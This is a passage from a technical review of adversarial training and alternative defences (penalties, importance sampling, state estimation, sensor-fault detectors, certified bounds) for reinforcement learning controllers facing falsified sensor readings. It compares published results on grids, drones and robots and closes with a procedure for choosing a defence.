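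The PGD-trained controller's lack of violations under attack is harder to explain. A reading of 1.00 could come from a true voltage of 0.90 or 1.10, which need opposite corrections, so the controller can't be relying on individual voltage readings. It could be using the pattern across many buses, or the inputs that the adversary can't alter. It may also have learned settings that suit nearly all the test conditions, which came from three daily demand profiles scaled to between 80% and 120%. Its switching rate changed with the type of attack, so the voltage readings do affect what it does. Running a fixed daily schedule of device settings on the same days would show how much it needs the readings.

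### A drone with a false position

In *Curriculum-Adapted Robust Reinforcement Learning for UAV Deconfliction in Adversarial Environments* (posted June 2025, revised October 2026), Panda, Perrusquia and Guo tested whether training against gradient attacks prepares a drone for a different kind of attack. Their simulated drone flies about 13 distance units to a fixed goal, past moving obstacles. Its inputs are the relative positions of the goal and the nearest obstacle, and that obstacle's velocity. The drone gets its own position from satellite navigation, so an attacker who fakes the satellite signal shifts both relative positions by the same amount. The controller has no second position sensor to check against.

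The controller first trained alongside an adversary that contributed a tenth of every command. In the second stage, the curriculum, it faced PGD attacks on its observations, with a budget that rose in steps of 0.25 to 4.0. The curriculum adjusted the critic using temporal-difference errors, which measure how far the critic's estimate for one state differs from the reward plus its discounted estimate for the next state. At each new budget, training pulled the distribution of these errors towards the distribution from the previous budget, to keep the critic from forgetting what it had learned.

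The spoofing test in the 2025 version added a constant error of 0.05 units to the drone's position while it flew among eight obstacles. Unlike the training attacks, this error was persistent and didn't depend on the controller's gradients.

| Controller | PGD, ε = 4 | PGD, ε = 5 | Spoofing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, no defence | −52.9 | −50.6 | −71.2 |
| Adversary adds to each command | −89.0 | −73.2 | −307.1 |
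| Adversary sometimes takes over | −74.3 | −72.5 | −248.0 |
| Smoothness penalty | −55.7 | −54.4 | −363.1 |
| Practice on several attack strengths | −59.0 | −59.9 | −327.8 |
| Curriculum | −49.4 | −47.8 | −60.1 |

*Average reward, from the 2025 version of the study by Panda and colleagues.*

The curriculum controller did best in every column, and the undefended controller came second. Compared with the undefended controller, the curriculum reduced the loss under spoofing by about 16%. Under PGD it gained only 5% to 7%, or roughly a third of the standard deviation in the scores. Its gains over the other robust controllers were much larger, mostly because those controllers did so badly.

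Their failure is surprising, since the spoofing error is only a thirtieth of the drone's 1.5-unit safety radius. Part of the reason may be that the smoothness penalty used a budget of 4.0, which is 80 times the spoofing error if both use the same scale, though that is unclear. A penalty for such large errors could lead a controller to make little use of its position. The training settings also list as few as 40 episodes for this method, so the controller may not have finished learning.

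The PGD scores are poor estimates of the worst case. Five of the six controllers scored better at ε = 5 than at ε = 4, so the search at ε = 5 must have missed errors that were more harmful than the ones it found. The 2025 comparison also reports no scores with true measurements, so it is unclear how much the curriculum reduces performance in normal flight.

In the revised version, the curriculum controller completed 99–100% of missions under constant spoofing, compared with 20–24% for the best of the robust alternatives. It also beat the undefended controller. A second attack changed the position error during flight so that obstacles seemed farther away than they were. Under this attack, the curriculum controller earned the highest rewards and needed up to 22% fewer steps than the best robust alternative. These results are decent evidence that training on gradient attacks can help against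 satellite spoofing. But Panda and colleagues used tests under constant spoofing to justify the final budget and the size of each increase, so that attack was not fully held out. They also note that the comparison reflects their particular versions of the rival methods, and that tests with independently trained controllers are still needed.

The paper also offers a mathematical guarantee that limits the loss under a new attack if the temporal-difference errors stay close to those from the last stage of training. The proof has a gap, because it assumes that when these errors have similar distributions, the changes of state must too. The standard result for smooth functions is only that similar input distributions give similar output distributions. For example, a function that returns the same number for every input is smooth, but its outputs have the same distribution whatever the inputs are.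 The case for the curriculum therefore depends on the simulations.

*ARMOR* (Dash, Chan and colleagues, 2025) instead estimates the drone's true state from its past readings, without repeated adversarial training.

### Robots that steer by camera and laser scanner

The strongest published criticism of adversarial training is *Adversarial Training is Not Ready for Robot Learning* (Lechner, Hasani and colleagues, 2021), which studied a physical robot that follows a person. The robot used two neural networks. One recognized hand gestures in camera images and switched the robot on or off. The other used scans from a lidar, a laser range-finder, to choose one of seven movements. Both networks learned from labelled examples rather than by reinforcement learning.

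Lechner and colleagues argue that average accuracy hides how a robot fails. They distinguish three kinds of error, using a loss that measures how wrong an output is and a threshold η for a serious mistake:

- **Transient error:** the loss exceeds η for one input but not for any other input within a distance ε. The robot might misread a single camera image and lurch.
- **Systematic error:** the loss exceeds η for every input, as when the robot always pulls to the left.
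- **Conditional error:** the average loss exceeds η in one set of situations and stays below η in all others. The robot might fail only in narrow hallways.

They also extend adversarial training to what they call safety domains. A safety domain is a set of inputs that all require the same kind of output. For example, no scan that shows an object within 20 cm ahead should produce a forward movement. Training minimizes

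(average loss on the examples) + λ × (average over the domains of the worst loss in each)

where λ sets the weight of the safety requirement. Ordinary adversarial training corresponds to small domains around each training example.

Their main theorem concerns a network that has trained until its worst loss in any safety domain is at most δ. Its expected loss inside the domains is then no greater than its expected loss outside them. The proof has two steps:

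1. Inside a domain, no loss can exceed the worst one, so the average is at most δ.
2. Outside the domains, the expected loss is at least the average training loss, which is at least δ.

The second step depends on strong assumptions. One is that the training loss is a lower bound on the loss for new data. Another is that δ is no larger than the training loss, which rules out tasks the network can fit almost perfectly. The theorem also requires bounded domains and labels that don't contradict the training examples.

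Even if these assumptions hold, the theorem doesn't show that adversarial training makes a controller worse. Suppose ordinary training gives a loss of 0.3 everywhere, while safety training with δ = 0.1 gives 0.05 inside the domains and 0.12 outside. The second controller is better everywhere and still satisfies the theorem. The theorem predicts where the remaining errors will be, so evidence that training causes harm has to come from the experiments.

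| Strictness of training | Lidar: accuracy | Lidar: scenarios completed | Camera: accuracy | Camera: misread gestures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (ordinary) | 84.7% | 7 of 7 | 98.4% | 2 |
| 1 | 76.8% | 5 of 7 | 92.8% | 2 |
| 2 | 73.4% | 4 of 7 | 71.9% | 18 |
| 3 | 53.2% | 0 of 7 | – | – |

*Accuracy on held-out true measurements, and results on the physical robot. For the lidar, strictness is the level of the safety requirement. For the camera, it is the FGSM budget in brightness steps out of 255. From Lechner and colleagues (2021).*

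The lidar failures at levels 1 and 2 happened only while the robot was moving forward, close to situations in which the safety requirement forbids moving forward. They were therefore conditional errors, as the theory predicts. The camera errors were spread across all seven scenarios, so Lechner and colleagues interpret them as transient.

These robot tests included no attacks, so they measure the defence's drawbacks but not its benefits. Certain tampering with the scan could make the ordinary lidar network drive forward with a large object 10 cm away, while the safety-trained networks were proven unable to do so.

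The camera result at strictness 2 also looks like a training failure. The network classified only 32.5% of attacked training images correctly. About 45% of the images show the idle gesture, so a program that ignored the camera and always output "idle" would have done better under any attack. Lechner and colleagues trained only the last few layers, which may not have been enough for the network to learn a robust response.

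### The 2022 follow-up

Lechner, Amini and colleagues tested 456 models on the gesture and lidar tasks and on simulated driving to see whether newer techniques would change this conclusion (*Revisiting the Adversarial Robustness-Accuracy Tradeoff in Robot Learning*, 2022). The techniques included larger networks, smoother activation functions, vision transformers (which process an image as a sequence of patches) and adversarial weight perturbation (which also disturbs the network's weights during training).

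In the driving task, the network learned from a human driver to steer by camera. Most ordinary networks completed all 200 runs without leaving the road in summer and winter conditions, which resembled the training data. None of the networks trained with large attack budgets could drive safely. Adversarial training also made every model much worse in conditions absent from the training data, especially autumn. On the lidar task, the safety requirement lowered accuracy by about ten percentage points, and widening the network recovered a few of them. No safety-trained network reached the 80% accuracy that the earlier robot tests suggested was necessary.

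Lechner and colleagues concluded that the loss of ordinary accuracy still outweighed the gain in robustness by an order of magnitude. The largest vision transformer in their gesture results was an exception. Its accuracy on true images was 85.9% after ordinary training and 88.9% after adversarial training with weight perturbation, and its accuracy under attack rose from 20.8% to 89.7%.

The most accurate ordinary network, a smaller transformer, scored 94.1% on true images but only 0.8% under attack. The better choice therefore depends on how often attacks happen. If a fraction p of images is under attack, the two networks have equal average accuracy when

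94.1(1 − p) + 0.8p = 88.9(1 − p) + 89.7p

which gives p of about 5.5%. This is approximate because the scores with and without attacks come from different images. Most robots will face attacks far less often than that, so the ordinary network wins on average accuracy. An operator who fears one very costly attack could still reasonably choose the other.

### What carries over to reinforcement learning

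These controllers learned from demonstrations, and some of the criticism depends on that. The gesture network had about 1,800 training images and a correct label for each. A reinforcement learning controller can collect millions of steps from a simulator, and because those steps include the consequences of its mistakes, it can learn to recover from a bad action. The theorem also doesn't apply directly to reinforcement learning, because it requires a correct output for every input and reinforcement learning has only rewards.

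Training for the worst case can still lower average performance, as it did on three of the four simulated robots in Zhang and colleagues' 2021 comparison. Errors can also cluster in situations that the adversary doesn't cover. A controller that scores well in the training simulator may also behave badly on a real robot, however it was trained.

Later work confirms that controllers trained on demonstrations are easy to attack. *How Vulnerable Is My Learned Policy?* (2025) tested five popular methods for teaching robots to handle objects, including diffusion policies, which produce an action by gradually removing noise. All five were highly vulnerable to universal perturbations, error patterns computed in advance and reused on new images. Attacks made for one method often worked on others. These results strengthen the case for defending such controllers, but they don't show that adversarial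 training would be a good way to do it.

Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2024) provide a closer comparison in *Rethinking Robustness Assessment*, because they attacked reinforcement learning controllers on a four-legged robot called ANYmal. One of these controllers had been used in an underground robotics competition run by DARPA, the US defence research agency. The learned adversary could falsify the robot's orientation estimate, send it misleading movement commands and, in simulation, push it. The researchers did not attack the joint sensors because modern ones have negligible errors.

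Shi and colleagues rewarded the adversary for making the robot fall or hit its body on something. They avoided the usual choice, the controller's reward with its sign reversed, because that reward mostly measures how well the robot keeps to the commanded speed, and an adversary could lower it a lot just by slowing the robot down. They also penalized abrupt changes in the attack, since plain reinforcement learning produced errors that jumped between their limits, unlike real orientation errors. Even with this penalty, a sequence of small false inputs made the competition controller lose its balance on flat ground.

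They then trained the controllers further, with some simulated robots under attack and the rest under ordinary random disturbances. They report a notable gain in robustness, and they checked their results on the real robot. They warn that attacking too many of the simulated robots makes the controller overcautious. In a simple demonstration, they further trained a controller against an adversary that could push sideways in only one direction. A new adversary that could push in both directions still made the robot fall, mostly by pushing in the direction missing from training. The water-tank controller that trained only on errors of +b had the same weakness.

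### Comparing the conditions

| Plant | What the adversary could falsify | Test | Effect of adversarial training when measurements are true |
|---|---|---|---|
| Power grid | All bus voltages, by twice the permitted deviation | Simulation | About 5% better |
| Drone | Relative positions and obstacle velocity in training, own position in tests | Simulation | No figures in the 2025 comparison |
| Person-following robot | Every pixel by 1 or 2 brightness steps, or lidar scans with a near object | Hardware | Mostly worse |
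| Simulated car | Every pixel, by up to 8 brightness steps | Simulation | Worse, especially in new conditions |
| Four-legged robot | Orientation, commands and pushes | Simulation and hardware | Overcautious if attacks are too frequent |
| Wind farm | Four signals per turbine, beyond the range of the wind | Simulation | Some controllers lost the skill, some relearned it |

If the adversary can alter every sensor, more sensors can increase a gradient attack's advantage over random errors. In the earlier example of a controller that adds up n inputs, the advantage was a factor of about √n. That factor is about 11 for the voltages of 123 buses and about 443 for a colour image of 256 × 256 pixels, which has 196,608 inputs. Real networks are not that simple, but the difference helps to explain how a change of two brightness steps, invisible to a person, can make a network classify a stop gesture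 as a start gesture.

Redundancy can help when some inputs stay accurate. The grid controller always had accurate values for its own settings and the batteries' charge, which may partly explain why it coped with such large voltage errors. But the four-legged robot had accurate joint sensors throughout and still lost its balance, so accurate inputs help only if the controller has learned to use them to check the false ones.

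The physical size of the errors is a poor guide to how hard they are to handle. The grid controller withstood errors of twice the permitted deviation, while the gesture network failed to learn with errors of less than 1% of the brightness range. It matters more whether one action works for every true state that could have produced the reading. A grid may have device settings that keep the voltage within limits over a wide range of demand, but a robot that has to choose between starting and stopping has no option in between.

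The tests may also have favored the grid and drone studies, because each trained and tested its controllers in the same simulator under similar conditions. The person-following robot had to work in real rooms and lighting after training on about two thousand examples, and the adversarially trained simulated car did worst in seasons it had not seen in training. If reinforcement learning controllers also lose more from adversarial training in unfamiliar conditions, simulator results will understate how much it reduces performance on a real plant.

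Adversarial training clearly improved performance with true measurements in two cases, both where ordinary training had done poorly. The undefended grid controller broke the voltage limits even with true measurements. After ordinary training, the largest vision transformer scored 8 points below the smallest, probably because it was too big for so few images, and adversarial training may have reduced its overfitting. Where ordinary training already worked well, as with the lidar network and the simulated car, adversarial training made performance worse. Training the undefended grid controller until it stayed within the voltage limits when given true measurements would show whether any of the 5% gain remains.

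## Deciding between a trained adversary and other defences

Training a controller against an adversary takes a lot of computation and often makes the controller perform worse when its sensors are accurate. Before choosing this defence, an engineer should check whether another would protect the plant as well with smaller drawbacks.

### The RobustRLlib benchmark

In October 2026, Chen and colleagues released RobustRLlib, a library of 17 methods for training robust controllers, with six ordinary methods for comparison. In most tests they trained each controller with five random seeds, froze it and ran it for 20 episodes under each disturbance. The benchmark has 273 disturbance settings, but the main set of 220 contains no false measurements. Most of those 220 settings change the plant, for example its gravity, friction or motor strength. The robust methods beat the ordinary ones by an average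 of 10.3 points at the mildest of four disturbance levels and by 5.1 at the harshest, on a scale where a random controller scores about 0 and a very good one about 100.

The comparison between methods on false measurements uses only Hopper and five settings. Three settings add random noise, and the other two are action-difference attacks with budgets of 0.02 and 0.05. Alternating training combined with memory and a smoothness penalty ranked first among the methods that learn in a simulator.

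The winner's first place is weak evidence in its favour, because the only other simulator-trained method designed for false measurements was alternating training without the memory and the penalty. The ranking therefore doesn't show whether a penalty alone would have done as well. The winner also trained for about 5 million steps, compared with 2 million for ordinary PPO and 1 million for SAC. None of the tests used a learned adversary. The library's action-difference attack requires a network without memory, and the paper doesn't explain how the group applied it to the winner, which has an LSTM.

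The benchmark is more informative about other problems. SAC controllers trained with randomly varied physics did best when the physics changed or commands arrived late. An engineer mainly worried about those problems should probably try that training first.

### Penalties that need no adversary

*A Unified and Constrained View of Regularization-Based Robust Reinforcement Learning*, from September 2026, covers three training penalties. The first is the smoothness penalty from an earlier section. The second, RADIAL, recalculates PPO's objective as if false readings had made good actions as unlikely as possible and bad actions as likely as possible. The third, WocaR, trains an extra network to estimate the return under attack and favors actions that keep this estimate high.

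The paper shows how the three are related. Let J be the return with true measurements and J′ the return under the worst adversary. The advantage A(s,a) = Q(s,a) − V(s) measures how much better an action is than the controller's average. For RADIAL, the paper proves that

J − J′ ≤ −(average A of the actions taken under attack) / (1 − γ) + α × (average TV between the action probabilities with and without the attack)

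RADIAL reduces the part that contains A, and the smoothness penalty reduces the part that contains TV. WocaR's bound has the same structure, which is a reason to add the smoothness penalty to either method.

The paper also corrects the constant in Zhang and colleagues' bound on lost reward. With γ = 0.99 and rewards between 0 and 1, the constant rises from 19,802 to 20,000. The bound is still far too loose to guarantee a useful score, so the case for combining penalties has to rest on test results.

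The same three researchers also wrote a paper on adversarial importance sampling (Andam and colleagues), which the next part explains. In both papers, they trained controllers for 2 million steps with the same small network and attacked each design with 2,328 learned adversaries, so the results can be compared in one table. Each cell gives the score with true measurements, then the worst-case score.

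| Defence | Hopper | Walker2d | HalfCheetah | Training hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alternating training, plain learned adversary | 3,261 / 869 | 6,132 / 222 | 5,401 / 343 | 2.5 |
| Alternating training, PA-AD | 3,106 / 615 | 5,781 / 1,624 | 4,294 / 1,934 | 4.6 |
| Smoothness penalty | 3,555 / 1,129 | 6,129 / 401 | 4,903 / 3,796 | 2.2 |
| RADIAL | 3,487 / 859 | 3,114 / 543 | 4,054 / 4,028 | 2.4 |
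| RADIAL and smoothness | 2,877 / 1,054 | 4,588 / 3,977 | 5,272 / 4,614 | 2.5 |
| WocaR and smoothness | 3,147 / 1,151 | 4,800 / 4,444 | 4,786 / 4,397 | 2.8 |
| Smoothness, self-tuning weight | 2,276 / 1,074 | 5,763 / 3,866 | 4,983 / 4,802 | 2.5 |
| RADIAL and smoothness, self-tuning weight | 2,617 / 1,487 | 5,585 / 4,644 | 5,903 / 3,728 | 3.0 |
| Adversarial importance sampling | 2,600 / 1,569 | 4,627 / 2,155 | 4,781 / 4,111 | 1.7 |

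*Average reward over 1,000 episodes per attack, leaving out the highest and lowest quarters. From Andam and colleagues and *A Unified and Constrained View of Regularization-Based Robust Reinforcement Learning*.*

On each robot, the best method without an adversary had a worst-case score at least 1.8 times that of the better version of alternating training. Adding the smoothness penalty helped RADIAL and WocaR on all three robots. On Walker2d, WocaR's worst-case score was 185 alone and 4,444 with the penalty.

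But this is the simplest form of alternating training. Zhang and colleagues' full version trains the controller for 5 million steps and adds memory and a smoothness penalty, which more than doubled its worst-case score on HalfCheetah in 2021. The new table is good evidence that an adversary alone is a poor substitute for a penalty, but it doesn't show how the full version would do against the same 2,328 adversaries.

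The penalties can also lower performance when the measurements are accurate. On Hopper, the two most robust controllers scored about 2,600 with true measurements, roughly a quarter less than the controller with a plain smoothness penalty.

The penalty's weight usually takes many trial runs to set. The self-tuning versions adjust it during training instead. The engineer chooses a tolerable loss, say η = 20% of the ordinary return, and after each batch the program updates the weight λ:

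λ ← max(0, λ + ν × (estimated limit on the loss − η|J|))

Here ν is a learning rate. The weight rises while the estimated loss is too large and falls once the loss is acceptable. A tolerance of 20% gave the most consistent results. A tighter tolerance could reduce the score under attack. On HalfCheetah under the Robust Sarsa attack, self-tuning RADIAL scored 888 at 10%, compared with 4,680 at 20%.

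The tolerance is only a target, because the program leaves out part of the bound and estimates its constants from recent data. With a tolerance of 20%, the controller trained with the self-tuning smoothness penalty still lost 53% of its reward on Hopper. The two percentages aren't strictly comparable, though, because the tolerance applies to the discounted return, which gives little weight to a fall late in the episode.

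Andam and colleagues also found a mistake in the original software for the smoothness penalty. Early in training, the search for the worst reading had almost no randomness and started at the true state, where the gradient is zero, so it could hardly move. The mistake was carried into later software. Zhang and colleagues used this kind of search for controllers with memory, so the penalty may have contributed less to their full combination than they intended.

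### Estimating an attack from ordinary runs

Adversarial importance sampling replaces the attacker with a calculation on data that PPO has already collected:

1. Run the controller on true measurements and store the steps.
2. For each stored state, calculate a range that contains every command a permitted false reading could cause.
3. Within that range, work out how unlikely a false reading could make each good action and how likely it could make each bad one.
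4. Give each stored run a weight, which is the product over its steps of the new probability divided by the old one.
5. Average the weighted returns to estimate the return under attack, and train the controller to raise this estimate or to bring it closer to the ordinary return.

Suppose a controller makes one choice per run, picking a good action worth 10 with probability 0.8 and a bad one worth nothing with probability 0.2. False readings could reduce the chance of the good action to 0.5. Runs without the attack are enough to estimate the return under attack if each good run gets a weight of 0.5/0.8 = 0.625 and each bad run gets 0.5/0.2 = 2.5. In ten runs with eight good choices, the weighted average is 8 × 0.625 × 10 / 10 = 5, which equals the return under attack.

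Long runs are harder because the ratios for each step multiply. If every step has a ratio of 0.9, a run of 100 steps gets a weight of about 0.00003 and hardly counts. Andam and colleagues therefore use short windows of each run and raise the budget gradually. Short windows can miss harm that appears later. The method also judges actions by their ordinary advantage, which is calculated as if all later readings were true, so it can miss the same delayed attacks that a critic-guided search can miss.

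It still had the best worst-case score on all three robots among the six defences in its own paper. On Walker2d, however, the smoothness penalty scored better when averaged over more than about the worst 2% of attacks. Both self-tuning penalties in the table above beat it on Walker2d, and the self-tuning smoothness penalty also beat it on HalfCheetah.

All these methods require less training, but they still need to be tested against adversaries. Attacking one design on one robot took about 1,400 processor-hours, while training the controller took two or three hours.

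### Learning to recover the true state

ARMOR, the drone controller by Dash and colleagues, learns to recognise attacks. In simulation, a network called the teacher receives the drone's state along with facts that a real drone would not have, such as which sensor is under attack, by how much and for how long. The teacher compresses this into a summary of 20 numbers, and a PPO controller learns to fly from the summary. A second network, the student, then learns to produce the same summary from the last 200 steps of sensor data. In flight, the student replaces the teacher and the controller stays the same.

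The group compared ARMOR with a controller trained with Pinto and colleagues' adversarial method. A mission succeeded if the drone finished within 5 metres of its goal.

| Test | Adversarial training | ARMOR |
|---|---|---|
| Attacks on five sensors, average | 83% | 88% |
| Slowly growing satellite position errors | 63% | 81% |
| Trained on position errors, tested on gyroscope errors | 0% | 60% |
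| Trained on gyroscope errors, tested on position errors | 5% | 70% |

*Missions completed in simulation, from Dash and colleagues.*

ARMOR did slightly better than the other controller on familiar attacks and much better on unfamiliar ones. It never crashed under slowly growing errors, while the other controller crashed in 18% of missions. It reached a similar reward in about half the training steps, and without attacks it flew as well as a conventional controller.

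The comparison may overstate ARMOR's advantage, because ARMOR uses 200 steps of history and the paper doesn't mention any memory in the baseline. Alternating training with an LSTM would be a fairer baseline. All the attacks also followed preset patterns, such as a drift or an oscillation. Nobody trained a new adversary against the finished controller, so its worst-case performance could be much lower than these tests showed.

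ARMOR also can't recover information that the sensors don't contain, such as a constant error in the water tank's only sensor. A drone has several sensors whose readings can be partly checked against each other, so the student has more information to use.

### Finding the false sensor

If a plant has overlapping sensors, the controller can instead identify the false one and stop using it. *Active Bayesian Inference for Robust Control under Sensor False Data Injection Attacks* (Andersson and Dán, 2026) does this for a pole on a cart with three sensors. A wheel encoder measures the cart's position and speed, a camera measures the cart's position and the pole's angle, and a motion sensor measures acceleration and the pole's rate of turn.

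A detector compares each estimated quantity with a prediction and raises an alarm when the two disagree. The method uses a map of which sensors feed which estimates, so alarms on both position and speed point to the encoder. Bayes' rule turns the alarms into a probability that each sensor is giving false readings. Suppose that probability starts at 1%, and the detector raises an alarm 70% of the time when the readings are false and 5% of the time when they are not. Each alarm multiplies the odds by 14, so the probability rises to 12% after one alarm, 66% after two and 97% after three. This calculation assumes the alarms are independent, but the actual method accounts for their tendency to come in runs.

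When the readings could fit either explanation, the method pushes the cart to tell them apart. It picks the push that would make later readings differ most between the two explanations, while keeping the cart within safe limits under both. This works because the effect of a push depends on the pole's angle. It wouldn't work on the water tank, where opening the valve adds the same amount of water at any level.

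Once a sensor's readings look false, the program stops using that sensor and recalculates recent estimates from the others. In 50 simulated runs per scenario, the method failed far less often than five alternatives, which included filters that give less weight to outlying readings. In the longer attacks, all five alternatives let the pole fall every time. With no attack, the method did not increase the control error.

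The attacks were sudden, constant biases, which are relatively easy to detect. Andersson and Dán tested neither an attacker that adapts to the detector nor a controller trained against an adversary. The method also requires a good model of the plant and a known false-alarm rate. Still, it handles the persistent errors that smoothness penalties can't, if another sensor measures a related quantity.

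### Training a detector against an attacker

The trained opponent can also face a detector instead of the controller. Eghtesad, Vorobeychik and Laszka (2026), in *Adversarial Reinforcement Learning for Detecting False Data Injection Attacks in Vehicular Routing*, apply this to road traffic. Drivers choose routes from reported travel times, and an attacker falsifies those times to create congestion. The drivers' routing rule never changes. The detector watches the reported times and decides at each step whether to raise an alarm. It tries to minimize

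(total travel time) + (cost of a false alarm) × (number of false alarms)

The attacker tries to maximize travel time. The attacker and detector both learn by policy-space response oracles, described in an earlier section, which trains each new player against an equilibrium mixture of stored opponents. The resulting strategies reportedly come close to an equilibrium and clearly beat simpler detectors and attackers.

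A larger corruption of the measurements does more damage but is easier to detect, so the attacker has a reason to limit itself without a fixed budget ε. Instead of guessing ε, the engineer has to decide how bad a false alarm is compared with a missed attack, which may be easier. For example, if missing an attack is 19 times as bad as a false alarm, the detector should raise an alarm once the probability of an attack passes 1/(1 + 19), or 5%.

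The choice between a trained adversary and other defences depends on what happens after an alarm. In the model, a correct alarm ends the attack for good, because the navigation service can return to historical averages or trusted sensors. A walking robot may have no such fallback, and it could fall before the detector has enough evidence.

### What a certified bound adds

An attack shows only that a controller's worst case is at least as bad as its performance under that attack. A certified lower bound guarantees a minimum performance under every permitted measurement error, including errors that no adversary has found.

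The tank is simple enough to certify by hand. Suppose the controller corrects half the measured deviation, the sensor error is at most b, and unknown inflows or leaks change the level by at most d per step. Then

|x(t+1)| ≤ 0.5|x(t)| + 0.5b + d

If the level starts within b + 2d of the mark, the right-hand side never exceeds b + 2d, so the level always stays within that distance. With b = 10 cm and d = 2 cm, the distance is 14 cm, so a tank that overflows at 20 cm is safe against every such adversary. If the penalty is the squared deviation, the reward per step can't fall below −(b + 2d)².

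For a neural network, convex relaxation replaces each nonlinear unit with simple upper and lower limits and passes a whole range of readings through the network at once. The resulting range of commands is certain to contain every command the network could give for those readings. RADIAL and adversarial importance sampling use such ranges in training. Bounding the total reward, rather than a single command, also requires a model of how the plant responds, and the uncertainty can grow at every step.

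The ranges can also be much too wide. Andam and colleagues found that convex relaxation gave far larger estimates of how much a false reading could change the action than a ten-step gradient search did. The true change lies between the two estimates. A good certified score is very valuable, but a poor one may therefore mean either that the controller is fragile or only that the calculation is loose.

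A certificate also covers only one frozen controller, errors within the stated budget and a plant that behaves like the model. If the tank's sensor can be wrong by 20 cm, the certificate for 10 cm no longer applies, and the level could reach 24 cm.

### Choosing a defence

| Defence | What it requires | With true measurements | Kind of assurance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adversary, memory and penalty | Simulator and millions of extra steps | Worse on three of four robots in 2021 | Scores against the attacks tried |
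| Penalties or importance sampling | Simulator, no extra steps | Often worse, sometimes by a quarter or more | Scores against attacks, limits on single actions |
| ARMOR | Simulated attacks with known details, sensor history | About the same in one simulation | Success rate against preset attacks |
| Detector that drops sensors | Plant model and overlapping sensors | No extra control error in one simulation | Failure rate against preset biases |
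| Detector trained against an attacker | A way to end the attack after an alarm | Cost of false alarms | Approximate equilibrium in the simulator |

A sensible order is to try the defences that leave the controller alone before those that change it:

1. Find out whether the sensors contain enough information. If two true states can produce the same history of readings but need opposite actions, training can't solve the problem. Add a sensor, protect the existing one or use a fixed action that is safe in both states.
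2. Set up a simple baseline, such as a hand-written rule like the wind study's expert controller, with hard limits on dangerous commands. If it performs nearly as well as the learned controller, use it.
3. If the sensors overlap, add a detector. Measure the harm an attacker can do before the alarm, and the harm from errors too small to cause one. If both are acceptable and the plant can run without the dropped sensor, stop here.
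4. If small, fast-changing errors still do harm, add a smoothness penalty, and try combining it with RADIAL or WocaR. Set a limit on lost clean performance before training.
5. Train new adversaries against the result. If they still cause unacceptable harm, and the controller has memory or other sensors that could help it respond, train against an adversary and keep the penalty.
6. Give a comparison controller the same memory, penalty and number of steps, but train it on random errors that persist or wander within the same limits. Keep the adversarially trained controller only if it does clearly better in tests against new adversaries.

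A trained adversary is most likely to be worth using where harm builds up over many steps and the best attack depends on what the controller is doing, as on a walking robot. The frequency of attacks also matters. In Zhang and colleagues' 2021 tests on HalfCheetah, the full combination lost 960 points with true measurements and gained 5,466 under the worst attack. If only average reward counts, the worst attack would have to occur in at least 960/(960 + 5,466), or 15%, of episodes to justify the defence. If each attack on the undefended controller also caused damage worth 100,000 points, and the defence prevented that damage, this threshold would fall to 0.9%. The same calculation should then use the best simpler defence as the baseline instead of the undefended controller, because that is the real alternative.

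Some defences work well together. A penalty handles errors that change quickly, and overlapping sensors can reveal the slow ones. On some plants, the detector's alarm threshold can also set the adversary's limits, so that the controller trains on the errors the detector misses.

Dropping a sensor can disrupt a learned controller that expects a value for every input. Andersson and Dán avoid this by placing an estimator between the sensors and the controller, so the controller always receives a complete state. Without an estimator, training should include episodes for each sensor in which that sensor is missing. ARMOR could also be combined with a trained adversary, which would choose the attacks that the teacher and student learn from. That might reduce ARMOR's dependence on preset attack patterns, but Dash and colleagues did not try it.
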